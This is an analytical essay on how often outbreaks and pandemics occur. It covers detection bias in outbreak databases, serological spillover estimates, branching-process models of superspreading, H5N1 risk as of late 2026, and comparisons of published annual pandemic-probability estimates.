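Researchers can compare two incomplete lists of outbreaks to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one database has 120 outbreaks, another has 90, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the 90 outbreaks in the second, or two-thirds. If it also contains two-thirds of all outbreaks, the true total is 120 ÷ (2/3) = 180. The two databases together contain 150 different outbreaks, so about 30 are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

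The method assumes that being on one list makes an outbreak no more likely to be on the other. Outbreak databases break this assumption. For example, Talisuna and colleagues used ProMED and GIDEON, among others, but GIDEON takes some of its information from ProMED. Copying makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. An outbreak in a district with no laboratory and no journalists is also likely to be missing from every list.

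Blood tests can detect past infections without relying on the databases. A person who has recovered from an infection usually carries antibodies for some time, even if no doctor diagnosed it. Sánchez, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A strategy to assess spillover risk of bat SARS-related coronaviruses in Southeast Asia*, used antibody data to estimate how often people catch coronaviruses related to the one that caused the 2003 SARS epidemic. They mapped where the bats that carry these viruses live and how many people live in the same areas. They combined these maps with data on how many people have contact with bats, what share of people tested have antibodies, and how long the antibodies last.

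The logic of the last step is simple:

infections per year ≈ people exposed × share with antibodies ÷ years that antibodies last

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people are exposed, 1% of them have antibodies, and antibodies last two years. About 5,000 people must then be infected each year to keep the share at 1%. Sánchez and colleagues drew random values for the uncertain inputs many times and got a median of 66,280 infections a year, with a 95% interval from 65,351 to 67,131.

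That interval is far too narrow to reflect the full uncertainty. *Serological Evidence of Bat SARS-Related Coronavirus Infection in Humans, China* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018), one of the few antibody surveys for these viruses, found antibodies in six of 218 villagers who lived near bat caves. Allowing for chance alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. That sixfold range doesn't account for how long antibodies last or whether the test reacted to some other coronavirus. The published interval seems to describe how precisely the simulation estimated its own median. An earlier version of the study had a median of about 50,000 and a mean of about 400,000, so some of the simulated values must have been far above the median.

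Even if the estimate is ten times too high, surveillance systems still miss thousands of infections a year. Most of these infections probably never spread beyond the first person. They still matter for base rates, because counting only detected spillovers makes a spillover look much more likely to lead to an epidemic than it is.

### Are outbreaks becoming more frequent?

Recorded outbreaks have become more frequent, but better detection alone can produce that pattern. Suppose that 300 outbreaks occur every year. If surveillance detects 40% of them, 120 are recorded. If detection improves to 60%, 180 are recorded, an apparent rise of 50%. Even if the true number fell by a fifth, to 240, the same improvement in detection would raise the recorded number from 120 to 144.

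Historians have the same problem over much longer periods. In *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 5,338 records of epidemics in China from 674 BC to 1911. Only 247 come from the roughly two thousand years before the Ming dynasty began in 1368, while 3,193 come from the Qing dynasty alone. Liu and colleagues warn that the increase after 1400 may partly reflect better documentation.

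Studies of recent decades have tried to correct for reporting effort. Jones, Patel and colleagues (2008), in *Global trends in emerging infectious diseases*, listed 335 occasions between 1940 and 2004 when a disease first emerged in people, including new drug-resistant strains of known bacteria. They measured reporting effort by the number of articles the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published each year. After this adjustment, the number of new diseases and strains still rose significantly over time, with a peak in the 1980s that coincided with the spread of HIV.

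An article count is a rough measure of how hard people are looking for disease. It reflects what well-funded researchers chose to write about, and is a poor guide to whether a rural clinic could send off a blood sample. It also depends partly on the outbreaks themselves, because researchers write articles about a new disease like AIDS. The adjustment could therefore be too weak or too strong. Rosenberg, Johansson and colleagues (2013) showed in *Search strategy has influenced the discovery rate of human viruses* that the pace at which scientists found new viruses depended on how they searched, so a rise in discoveries does not necessarily mean that more new diseases are emerging.

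Smith, Goldberg and colleagues (2014), in *Global rise in human infectious disease outbreaks*, counted outbreaks of known diseases as well as new ones. They took 12,102 outbreaks between 1980 and 2013 from the GIDEON database, or about 356 a year. They found that the number of outbreaks and the number of different diseases causing them both rose, even after controlling for surveillance, communications, geography and population at risk. Outbreak cases per person fell over the same period.

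Smith and colleagues interpret more outbreaks with fewer cases per person as a sign that countries may have become better at stopping outbreaks early. The same pattern would also appear if surveillance had started to find smaller outbreaks. ProMED began in 1994, partway through the period they studied, and supplied GIDEON with reports that might not have reached it before. National statistics on communications can capture only part of this change in reporting.

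Another approach is to study only outbreaks that are hard to miss. Meadows, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, did this in *Historical trends demonstrate a pattern of increasingly frequent and severe spillover events of high-consequence zoonotic viruses*. They found 75 spillover events between 1963 and 2019 involving a few dangerous viruses that people catch from animals, including Ebola, Marburg, Nipah and the virus behind SARS. They left out COVID-19. The number of events grew by about 5% a year (95% interval 3.2% to 6.8%) and deaths by about 9% (4.1% to 13.6%). If these trends continued, 2050 would have about four times as many events and twelve times as many deaths as 2020.

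Choosing deadly viruses probably reduces the problem. Growth of 5% a year from 1963 to 2019 is about a fifteenfold increase, and detection would have had to improve just as much to explain all of it. But scientists first identified Ebola in 1976, Nipah in 1999 and the SARS virus in 2003. Earlier outbreaks could not have been recorded under those names, so the number of viruses whose outbreaks could be counted grew over the period.

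The trend in deaths is weaker evidence because one epidemic near the end of the period, the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, caused more than 11,000 of the roughly 17,000 deaths in the study. This makes the trend a poor basis for a forecast thirty years ahead.

WHO's database doesn't settle whether outbreaks are becoming more frequent. WHO described a general decline in recorded events from 2010 to 2015, followed by a rise. In the next joint report, it described an increase since 2013 and attributed part of it to training and better use of the database. Talisuna and colleagues also concluded that epidemics in Africa were becoming more frequent, but warned that better surveillance and diagnosis could have biased the trend.

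A real increase is plausible, since there are more people, they travel more, and farms and towns keep spreading into wildlife habitat. The three global studies all find an increase using different data, but their agreement is only limited evidence of a real one, because better detection would raise the counts in all three. The direction of the trend is therefore more believable than any particular growth rate. A much better check would be to run the same antibody test on stored blood from the same places in different decades, because the samples wouldn't depend on whether a clinic had noticed an outbreak at the time.

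### Funding and membership since 2025

Detection may be getting worse in some places. The United States, long WHO's largest donor, gave notice of its withdrawal in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too. WHO's member states set the organisation's budget for 2026 and 2027 at $4.2 billion, about a fifth below the original proposal. In June 2026, the *Weekly Epidemiological Record* described "massively shrinking budgets" for development aid, which pays for much of the laboratory work in poorer countries.

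A country that leaves WHO doesn't automatically drop out of its outbreak records. The International Health Regulations are a separate treaty, and Liechtenstein and the Holy See belong to it without being members of WHO. WHO can also learn of American outbreaks from news reports and state health department websites. Lost funding for laboratories in other countries probably affects the count more, because WHO can't find an outbreak in the news if no clinic has diagnosed it and no journalist has heard about it.

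Other changes push the count up. In October 2025 WHO launched a new version of the software it uses to scan public information, which lets health teams identify new threats more quickly, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. WHO (2026) also announced a five-year strategy to enable every country to detect new threats within 24 hours by 2030. WHO's *Protecting lives everywhere* (2026) describes a growing number of health emergencies and severe funding constraints in 2025.

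Because some factors push the recorded totals up and others push them down, a change in the totals for 2025 or 2026 will be hard to interpret. In the example of 300 outbreaks a year, a drop in detection from 60% to 45% would cut the recorded number from 180 to 135. That would look like a 25% fall in outbreaks, even though just as many had happened and health workers had missed 45 more.

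## Why do so few outbreaks become pandemics?

Most outbreaks die out because most infections that reach people spread poorly from person to person. Epidemiologists measure this spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each case infects. R depends on the pathogen, but also on how many people a patient meets, how many of them are immune, and how soon health workers isolate the patient. Cholera, for example, can have a high R in a camp without clean water and an R near zero in a city with good sewers.

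If R is below 1, every chain of infection eventually ends. Suppose an animal infects one person and R is 0.8. That person infects 0.8 others on average, who infect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … equals 1/(1 − R), so the average chain has five cases, including the first. An R of 0.5 gives an average of two cases, and an R of 0.95 gives 20.

Most chains of transmission are shorter than the average, because a few long ones raise it. If everyone is equally infectious and the rest is luck, the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution. With an R of 0.8, 45% of chains then stop at the first patient, while the average chain has five cases.

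The formula also implies that, for any R below 1, R equals the share of cases caught from other people, so researchers can estimate it from case records. When R is 0.8, for example, the average chain has five cases, of which one was caught from an animal and four, or 80%, from other people.

### Why chains die out even when R is above 1

An infection with an R of 2 can still disappear if the first few patients happen to infect nobody. To work out how often this happens, researchers use a branching process, a model in which each case independently infects a random number of others. Let q be the chance that a chain starting from one case dies out. It dies out if the first case infects nobody, or infects one person whose own chain dies out, or infects two people whose chains both die out, and so on:

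q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

Here p₀ is the chance that a case infects nobody, p₁ the chance that it infects exactly one person, and so on. The value q = 1 always solves this equation, but when R is above 1 there is also a smaller solution, which is the correct one. For a Poisson distribution, the equation simplifies to q = exp(−R(1 − q)). When R is 2, q is about 0.20, so about 80% of introductions keep spreading.

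Real patients differ a great deal in how many people they infect. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, added this to the model with a dispersion parameter, k. The smaller k is, the more of the spread comes from a few people. The equation becomes:

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

With an R of 2 and a k of 0.1, q is about 0.89, so only about 11% of introductions take off. Patients still infect two people on average, but 74% infect nobody, compared with 14% under the Poisson distribution. Most chains end before they reach a superspreader, but those that reach one can grow very quickly.

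| R | Chance of taking off, Poisson | Chance of taking off, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 11% |
| 3 | 94% | 16% |

A k of 0.1 is realistic for some diseases. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* fitted a branching process to counts of imported and local cases in different countries early in the pandemic. For an R of 2.5, it estimated k at 0.1 (range 0.05 to 0.2), which suggests that about 10% of patients caused 80% of the spread. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives values of 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS.

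These estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat the last people in a recorded chain. Those people may have infected nobody, or contact tracers may have stopped before finding the people they infected. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* found that leaving them out raised estimates of k about tenfold, to 0.87 for SARS. With an R of 2, the chance that a single case starts a sustained outbreak is 16% if k is 0.16 and 47% if k is 0.87. Leaving out all the last cases probably overcorrects, because many of them did infect nobody, so the right figure is likely somewhere in between.

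Even if each introduction is unlikely to take off, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of introductions. If each has an 11% chance, the chance that at least one of ten takes off is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%.

An outbreak that starts to grow may still fall well short of a pandemic, because people can lower R. To bring an R of 2 below 1, they have to prevent more than half of transmission. In 2003 SARS reached more than two dozen countries before isolation and quarantine stopped it. These measures worked partly because SARS patients were most infectious once they were visibly ill. COVID-19 was much harder to stop because people often passed it on before they had symptoms.

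### One pandemic in about 1,850 events

Dividing the number of pandemics by the number of epidemic events gives a crude estimate of the share that become pandemics. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reported 1,483 epidemic events from 2011 to 2018, or about 185 a year. At that rate, there would have been about 1,850 from 2011 to 2020. One pandemic, COVID-19, began in that period, so the share is about 1 in 1,850, or 0.05%.

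The underlying rate is very hard to estimate from a single occurrence. The usual 95% interval for a count of one runs from an expected number of 0.025 to one of 5.6. If the expected number were 0.025, the chance of seeing at least one pandemic would be 2.5%. If it were 5.6, the chance of seeing one or none would also be 2.5%. Dividing both expected numbers by 1,850 gives a range from about 1 in 73,000 to about 1 in 330, a 220-fold difference.

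The interval also leaves out the choice of years, which matters a lot here. Ending the period in 2020 is hard to defend, because COVID-19 is the reason for choosing that year. Applying the same 185 events a year to other periods gives quite different ratios:

| Period | Events | Pandemics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2018 | 1,483 | 0 | none seen |
| 2009–2020 | about 2,220 | 2 | 1 in 1,110 |
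| 2011–2020 | about 1,850 | 1 | 1 in 1,850 |
| 2011–2026 | about 2,970 | 1 | 1 in 2,970 |

A broader definition of an event lowers the ratio further. WHO's *Annual Report 2018* (2019) lists 481 new events for that year because it covers health threats of every kind. At that rate, one pandemic in ten years would give a ratio of about 1 in 4,800. The numerator and denominator also use different units, since COVID-19 is one pandemic in the numerator but would add around 200 events to the denominator if counted country by country.

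A more serious problem is that the 1 in 1,850 figure is an average over diseases with very different chances of causing a pandemic, so no actual outbreak has that chance. Cholera makes up a large share of the events but has limited pandemic potential. Measles spreads extremely well, but it already circulates worldwide and most people are immune, so another outbreak would not start a pandemic.

If all the pandemic risk came from events like those involving MERS and animal influenza strains, which occur about 15 times a year, the ratio of pandemics to events for the decade would be about 1 in 150. Even that group is too broad, and a much narrower one would be new respiratory viruses that caused large outbreaks by spreading between people. Arguably four viruses have done so since 2000 (the 2009 influenza virus and the viruses behind SARS, MERS and COVID-19), and two of them caused pandemics.

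Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and choosing them with hindsight probably makes the share too high. But they do show how much the estimated chance of a pandemic depends on what is already known about an outbreak. A pandemic is very unlikely when all that is known is that WHO has recorded a new event, but the 1 in 1,850 figure no longer applies once a new virus is known to be spreading between people in several cities.

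### How agencies score pandemic potential

Agencies therefore judge pathogens one at a time or in groups. CDC does this for influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. According to CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*, experts assess the risk that each virus becomes able to spread continuously between people ("emergence") and how much damage it would do if that happened ("public health impact").

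The experts score each virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements. Four concern the virus itself, such as whether it binds better to human or animal cells. Three concern people, such as how many are already immune, and three concern where the virus is found and what it infects. CDC then calculates one weighted average for the emergence question and another for the impact question. Human infections count most toward emergence and antiviral treatment least, while disease severity counts most toward impact. Scores below 4 are low risk, scores from 4 to 7.9 are moderate, and scores of 8 or more are high.

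The tool is meant to rank viruses so that governments can decide which ones to develop vaccines against first. CDC writes that it cannot predict the next pandemic and is not a precise measure of risk. The scores are not probabilities, and a virus that scores 6 is not twice as likely to cause a pandemic as one that scores 3. The experts also give the range of scores they would accept from a colleague, and when the ranges for two viruses overlap, the ranking between them means little.

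WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* report (2024) covers far more pathogens and addresses a broader question. More than 200 scientists assessed 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria, using evidence on how they spread, how severe the diseases are, and what tests, vaccines and treatments exist. Assessing whole families is sensible because research on one member may help against an undiscovered relative. But the report sets research priorities, and it doesn't give an annual probability either.

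### H5N1 avian influenza in late 2026

H5N1, a bird flu virus, has infected people sporadically since 1997 without causing a pandemic. There were 1,005 reported human cases in 25 countries between January 2003 and 7 October 2026, or about 42 a year (Herriman, 2026, *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam*).

The virus reached American dairy cows by early 2024, and the United States has recorded 76 human infections with H5 viruses since April of that year. According to a European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control assessment, reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), the likely source was dairy cattle for 46 people and poultry farms for 24. Three people had contact with other animals, and three had no known animal contact.

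Five of the 76 cases came in October and November 2026, in Washington State and Oregon. One of the five patients died, the first death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). None of the patients' close contacts became a case. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) reports no identified person-to-person spread in the United States and rates the current risk to the public as low.

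Human cases of avian influenza have not risen steadily. The US total was 66 in early 2025, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) put it at 71 in May 2026. Fewer people may have caught the virus after the first wave in cattle, or fewer may have been tested. Recorded outbreaks in wild birds rose from 1,927 in one season to 7,860 in the next, according to the World Organisation for Animal Health's *High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (HPAI) Situation Report 88* (2026).

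CDC's most recent published scores for H5N1 viruses, from May 2025, are in the middle of the moderate band. CIDRAP's *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to earlier assessments* reports emergence scores of 5.59 for a virus from California and 5.21 for one from Washington State, with impact scores of 5.91 and 6.0. Both scored slightly lower than a Texas virus that CDC had assessed the year before. CIDRAP's *CDC pandemic review of US H5N1 virus on par with earlier assessments* reports that the Texas virus had only the sixth-highest emergence score when CDC compared it with 15 others. A different scoring system gives H5N1 a score of 3.28 out of 5, or "moderate-high". Jones and Beitelshees (2026), in *Trait-based ViTAP assessment of pandemic potential for US avian influenza A (H5N1)*, found that most of the uncertainty in that score came from transmission traits.

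A panel of forecasters polled for *Bird Flu* put the chance of at least 10,000 confirmed cases from human-to-human spread during 2025 at 4.5%. One member started from a base rate of 0.7% to 1% a year for an H5N1 pandemic and adjusted it up to 4.5% because the virus was spreading in mammals. Another started from 4% a year for any influenza pandemic and adjusted it down to 3.5% because bird flu had never spread continuously between people.

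As of June 2026, 25 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 29% chance of an H5N1 pandemic before 2030. Spread evenly over the remaining three and a half years, that is about 9% a year, twice the panel's figure for 2025. The gap is weak evidence that the risk has doubled, because the Metaculus group is small and the two questions have different thresholds.

Past results don't help much in choosing between forecasters. On Good Judgment Open, the crowd's final forecast was a 7% chance that WHO would declare an international emergency over H5N1 before 2026, while the panel's figure for a declaration was about 14%. WHO made no such declaration, but both groups had thought that more likely, so the result is little evidence that either forecasts better.

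### Near misses, or evidence of a barrier?

People draw opposite conclusions from H5N1's record. In *Bird Flu Pandemic Risk Dumpster Fire*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) argues that every human infection gives the virus another chance to adapt to people. Two influenza viruses that infect the same cell can also swap genes, so the change could be sudden. Rasmussen accepts that H5N1 may never cause a pandemic, but considers the risk far too high to leave the outbreak in cattle uncontrolled. CDC's scoring is consistent with her argument, since it gives human infections the most weight in assessing emergence.

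The counterargument is that bird flu has failed to start a pandemic a thousand times, which suggests something is stopping it. One of the *Bird Flu* forecasters said, "if it was going to happen, it would have already happened".

The two sides are mostly talking about different parts of one calculation:

pandemics per year = human infections per year × chance that an infection starts a pandemic

More infections give a virus more chances to start a pandemic, but repeated failures are evidence that the chance per infection is small. If something has not happened in n independent trials, a chance of more than about 3/n per trial is implausible. For 1,005 recorded infections, that limit is 0.3% per infection. Avian Flu Diary's *EID Journal* (2026) points out that antibody tests suggest many infections go unrecorded. The true limit is probably lower, because those infections did not start a pandemic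 either.

Even so, the lack of an H5N1 pandemic so far rules out less than the forecaster's remark implies. If the annual probability of one had been 1% since 2003, the chance of reaching today without one would be 79%. At 4% a year the chance would be 38%, and at the 9% implied by Metaculus it would be about 10%. The record is therefore evidence against 9% as a long-run average, but it is only weak evidence for choosing between 1% and 4%. Anyone who believes the annual probability is 9% today has to argue that it has risen.

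There is a reasonable case that the chance of an infection starting a pandemic has changed, because most of the thousand infections that failed to start one involved older versions of the virus, caught from poultry. If only the 76 recent American infections are relevant, the upper limit on that chance rises from 0.3% to about 4% per infection. The assumption that infections are independent is also doubtful, because a single change in the virus could raise the chance for every later infection.

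The case records give more direct evidence about the current virus. When R is below 1, the share of cases caught from other people roughly equals R. Even if all three Americans with no known animal contact caught H5 from another person, R would be only about 0.04 (3 of 76 cases). Doctors may well have missed some spread, but even if they missed four-fifths of the cases caught from people, R would be only about 0.2. The term "near miss" would therefore fit a chain of infections that ran through several households before dying out, but it poorly describes a farm worker with an eye infection who infects nobody.

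The barrier argument is fairly strong for the virus as it exists today but much weaker for one that has changed, so the source of each infection is more informative than the total number. One of the panel's forecasters said that several untraceable cases in random hospital screening would "massively increase the probability". In November 2026, border staff in China detected H5N1 in a traveller from Vietnam who had no known contact with animals. Two people in his household tested negative, as did later samples from him. One such case means little, but a cluster would be a reason to abandon the old base rate.

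## How often do pandemics happen, and how sure can we be?

Influenza viruses and coronaviruses have caused five generally accepted pandemics since 1900: influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19. That is about 3.9% a year, or one every 25 years. The 95% Poisson interval for the expected number of pandemics over this period is 1.6 to 11.7, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as one every 78 years or as high as one every 11 years.

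A looser definition makes the list longer. In 1977 an influenza strain that had been absent for about twenty years came back and spread worldwide, but it mostly infected young people, and some lists leave it out. Glennerster, Che and colleagues count SARS and HIV as pandemics in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*. SARS killed fewer than 1,000 people, while HIV has killed more than 40 million over four decades. Zika could also be counted.

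| What counts | Number since 1900 | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted influenza and coronavirus pandemics | 5 | 3.9% | 1.3% to 9.2% |
| The same, plus influenza in 1977 and SARS | 7 | 5.5% | 2.2% to 11.4% |
| The same seven, plus HIV and Zika | 9 | 7.1% | 3.2% to 13.5% |
| Only influenza and coronavirus pandemics at least as deadly as COVID-19, relative to population | 2 | 1.6% | 0.2% to 5.7% |

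The choice of list changes the rate by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty from having so few events. That uncertainty is much greater for pandemics as deadly as COVID-19, since one every 18 years and one every 500 years are both compatible with what has happened since 1900. To estimate the rate more precisely, researchers have to use other evidence, such as older pandemics, smaller epidemics or computer simulations.

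### Exceedance curves and the next 1918

Most of these researchers present their results as an exceedance curve, a tool used by insurers that gives the annual probability of a pandemic at or above each size. The area under this curve is the expected number of deaths per year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year has a 4% chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people and a 1% chance of one that kills 50 million. The curve is then at 5% for tolls up to 10 million and at 1% from there to 50 million, so the area is 0.05 × 10 million + 0.01 × 40 million = 900,000 deaths a year. Multiplying each toll by its probability gives the same total, and the rarer pandemic accounts for more than half of it (500,000).

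For the severe end of their influenza curve, Fan and colleagues had only one case, 1918, so they relied on a model made for the insurance industry. It put the annual risk of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1.0%. They then fitted a formula for the chance r that a pandemic exceeds severity s:

r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^−(1 + 1/(1 − f))

Here m sets the average severity and f sets how quickly the curve falls. Fan and colleagues estimated f at −2, which makes the exponent −4/3. This means that among very large pandemics, one ten times as severe is about 22 times rarer.

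"On the scale of 1918" is ambiguous because nobody knows how many people that pandemic killed. Fan and colleagues used at least 20 million deaths, or 1.1% of the world's population, but thought the true share was probably far higher. Historians put the deaths at 14 million in India alone, which had only 18% of the world's people. However, an earlier study estimated that a 1918-type pandemic would have killed 21 to 33 million people in 2015, less than 0.5% of the population. The range of 0.5% to 1.0% a year is therefore best read as the chance of a pandemic that kills 20 to 30 million people today, not one that kills the same share of humanity as in 1918.

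The expected toll of 720,000 deaths a year also depends on pandemics that have never happened. A pandemic that kills 33 million people and has a 1% chance of happening each year adds 330,000 expected deaths a year. Six moderate pandemics in three centuries, at 6 million deaths each, add another 120,000. These generous figures total 450,000, so at least 270,000 of the 720,000 must come from pandemics of sizes missing from the historical record.

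### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected data on 476 epidemics of all kinds since 1600, not just influenza, counting overlapping epidemics of the same disease as one. They estimated how often epidemics occur separately from how large they tend to be. Small epidemics are common enough to estimate how often epidemics start, and a long history makes it possible to estimate what share become very large.

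To compare epidemics across centuries, they calculated an intensity:

intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)

The 1918 influenza killed 32 million people over three years, by the estimate the study used, an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year when the study was written, an intensity of 0.33.

The estimated distribution of intensities comes from 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. Deaths and duration are known for 182 of these, and most of the others were small. The dataset excludes epidemics that were still going on, including HIV, malaria and COVID-19. It also excludes everything after the Second World War, because the aim was to leave out epidemics ended by vaccines or treatment, and these are often hard to identify. These exclusions give a clearer picture of how epidemics behave when medicine doesn't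 stop them, but they also mean that HIV, one of the deadliest epidemics of the past century, doesn't affect the estimated sizes.

The fitted formula gives the share of epidemics with an intensity above i:

H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001)/0.0113]^(−1/1.40)

The formula includes 0.38 because the other 62% of the epidemics had an intensity below 0.001, which today would mean fewer than about 8,000 deaths a year. For COVID-19's intensity of 0.33, the formula gives 2.6%, so about one epidemic in 38 is at least that intense. For the 1918 influenza, it gives 0.35%. The 1918 pandemic was 17 times as intense as COVID-19, but under the formula, epidemics at least that intense are only about seven times rarer.

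The last step is to multiply this share by the number of epidemics per year. Marani and colleagues used the rate from 2000 to 2019, when their dataset has seven epidemics, or 0.35 a year. (WHO counts about 200 epidemic events a year, but these are usually much smaller.) Multiplying 0.35 by 2.6% gives an annual probability of about 0.9%. Their own calculation allows for yearly changes in the number of epidemics and gives one COVID-scale event in 129 years, or 0.8% a year, and one event on the scale of 1918 in 877 years.

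These figures correct the first version of the paper, which estimated a COVID-scale event every 59 years and a 1918-scale event every 400. The dataset's page, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)*, mentions an error in the code, and the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The correction cut both probabilities by more than half, but some sources still give the old ones. For example, Duke University's announcement of the study, Penn's *Statistics say large pandemics are more likely than we thought*, gives the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 as 2% in any year.

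The paper's best-known number, a 38% chance of experiencing such a pandemic in one's lifetime, has also changed to 17%, although the summary box on the first page still has 38%. Both figures assume a life of 100 years and an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19, on the reasoning that COVID-19 might have killed eight times as many people if nobody had tried to slow it. For an epidemic only as intense as COVID-19 was, the corrected rate implies a 54% chance over 100 years.

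The published 95% interval for a COVID-scale event, 120 to 140 years, is too narrow. Marani and colleagues obtained it by randomly changing each historical death toll by up to 50% and refitting the formula. This allows for errors in old records but treats the number of recent epidemics, seven, as exact. A count of seven has a 95% interval of 2.8 to 14.4, and that uncertainty alone widens the published interval to about 60 to 320 years.

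### What one average costs

In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) asked how much governments should spend on vaccine factories before the next pandemic. Using the corrected estimates from Marani and colleagues, they put the annual probability of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1%, or one in 105 years. But setting a budget also requires an estimate of the average loss, which depends on how far the curve of epidemic severity extends beyond the largest known epidemics.

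They cut it off at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, the rate for the 1918 influenza if it killed 100 million people, the highest estimate they found credible. With this limit, they estimated the losses from deaths at $519 billion a year, valuing each life at $1.3 million. Lost output and schooling bring the total to $712 billion.

The study doesn't report expected deaths, but its dollar figure for losses implies about 240,000 a year after removing an allowance for people valuing their lives more highly as incomes grow. This is probably too low, because the calculation appears to count one year of deaths for each new epidemic, and severe pandemics often last two or three.

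The 1% also depends on the death toll used for COVID-19. Glennerster and colleagues list 21.3 million deaths from 2020 to 2022, which would be an intensity of about 0.9 over three years. But the same table gives an intensity of 0.32, which fits the much lower death toll governments reported. With an intensity of 0.9, their formula gives an annual probability of about 0.5%, or one such pandemic in 220 years.

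Glennerster and colleagues' estimate for all diseases is only a third of Fan and colleagues' estimate for influenza alone. Glennerster and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of years. Epidemics have been unusually rare since 2000, and they think a count going back to the 1700s gives too little weight to progress in medicine. This is reasonable, but it means their lower figure is based on the same seven recent epidemics.

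### A hundred thousand versions of next year

Simulations can include events missing from the historical record. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used them in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. They put the annual probability of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3%, or one every 33 to 50 years on average. A book version published in 2025 has the same main estimate.

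Their computer model first draws random values for the properties of a new outbreak. It then simulates the spread from region to region, accounting for travel, medical care, how well prepared each country is and what people do to slow the disease. Each simulated epidemic runs until transmission stops. Repeating this gave them 100,000 simulated years, each meant as a possible version of next year, not as part of a forecast of the distant future.

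Respiratory viruses cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year in these simulations, about 1.6 million from influenza and 0.9 million from coronaviruses. Viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola add 26,000. Most years have few deaths or none. The chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people is 4.2% a year, and the chance of one that kills at least 100 million is 0.6%.

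The estimate of 2% to 3% for COVID-19 is hard to reconcile with the 6.5 million deaths reported by the end of 2022, the toll Madhav and colleagues compare it with. In their results, a pandemic that kills at least 8 million people has an annual probability of 4.5%, and probabilities of 2% to 3% correspond to tolls of roughly 22 to 35 million. The estimate makes more sense if COVID-19's toll includes deaths that were not reported as COVID-19 deaths. Glennerster, Che and colleagues put excess deaths, those above the number normally expected, at 27 million by December 2023.

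Running more simulated years makes the results more precise but doesn't make the assumptions behind them more reliable. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals cover only the chance variation in which simulated years are sampled. They didn't publish an interval for the 2.5 million figure because it would suggest too much precision.

History provides a rough check on the model. Ten million deaths today would be about 0.13% of the world's population. If the chance of a respiratory pandemic killing at least that share had been 4.2% a year since 1900, we would expect about five such pandemics, but only the 1918 flu and COVID-19 clearly qualify. The chance of seeing two or fewer at that rate is about 10%. The model's rate therefore looks high for the period as a whole, though it could be right for today if the risk has risen.

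Madhav and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because it excludes bacteria, diseases spread by mosquitoes, and pathogens still unknown to science, as HIV once was. It also excludes laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, so it covers only natural risk.

### The estimates side by side

The headline figures differ partly because they refer to different pandemics, so the next table compares them at the same death tolls. For the two estimates based on intensity, the table assumes a three-year pandemic in a population of 7.8 billion, and the approximate values are calculated from their formulas. A toll of 130 million is roughly what the 1918 death rate would produce in today's population.

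| Estimate | At least 8 million deaths | At least 22 million deaths | At least 130 million deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count since 1900 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% | not calculated |
| Fan and colleagues (influenza only) | not given | 0.5% to 1.0% | not given | 720,000 |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | 0.8% | about 0.4% | 0.1% | not given |
| Glennerster and colleagues | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.1% | about 240,000 |
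| Madhav and colleagues (respiratory viruses) | 4.5% | 2.9% | about 0.4% | 2.5 million |

The two sets of estimates differ more when compared at the same death toll. The headline figures, 0.8% from Marani and colleagues and 2% to 3% from Madhav and colleagues, differ by a factor of about three, but at 8 million and at 22 million deaths the probabilities differ by a factor of about six. They are closer for the very largest pandemics, where neither group has much evidence.

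The simple count falls between the two estimates, and its interval of 0.2% to 5.7% includes both, so it can't show which is right. Fortune (2023) reported that the London company Airfinity forecast a 27.5% chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by 2033. That is about 3.2% a year over ten years, which is closer to the simulations.

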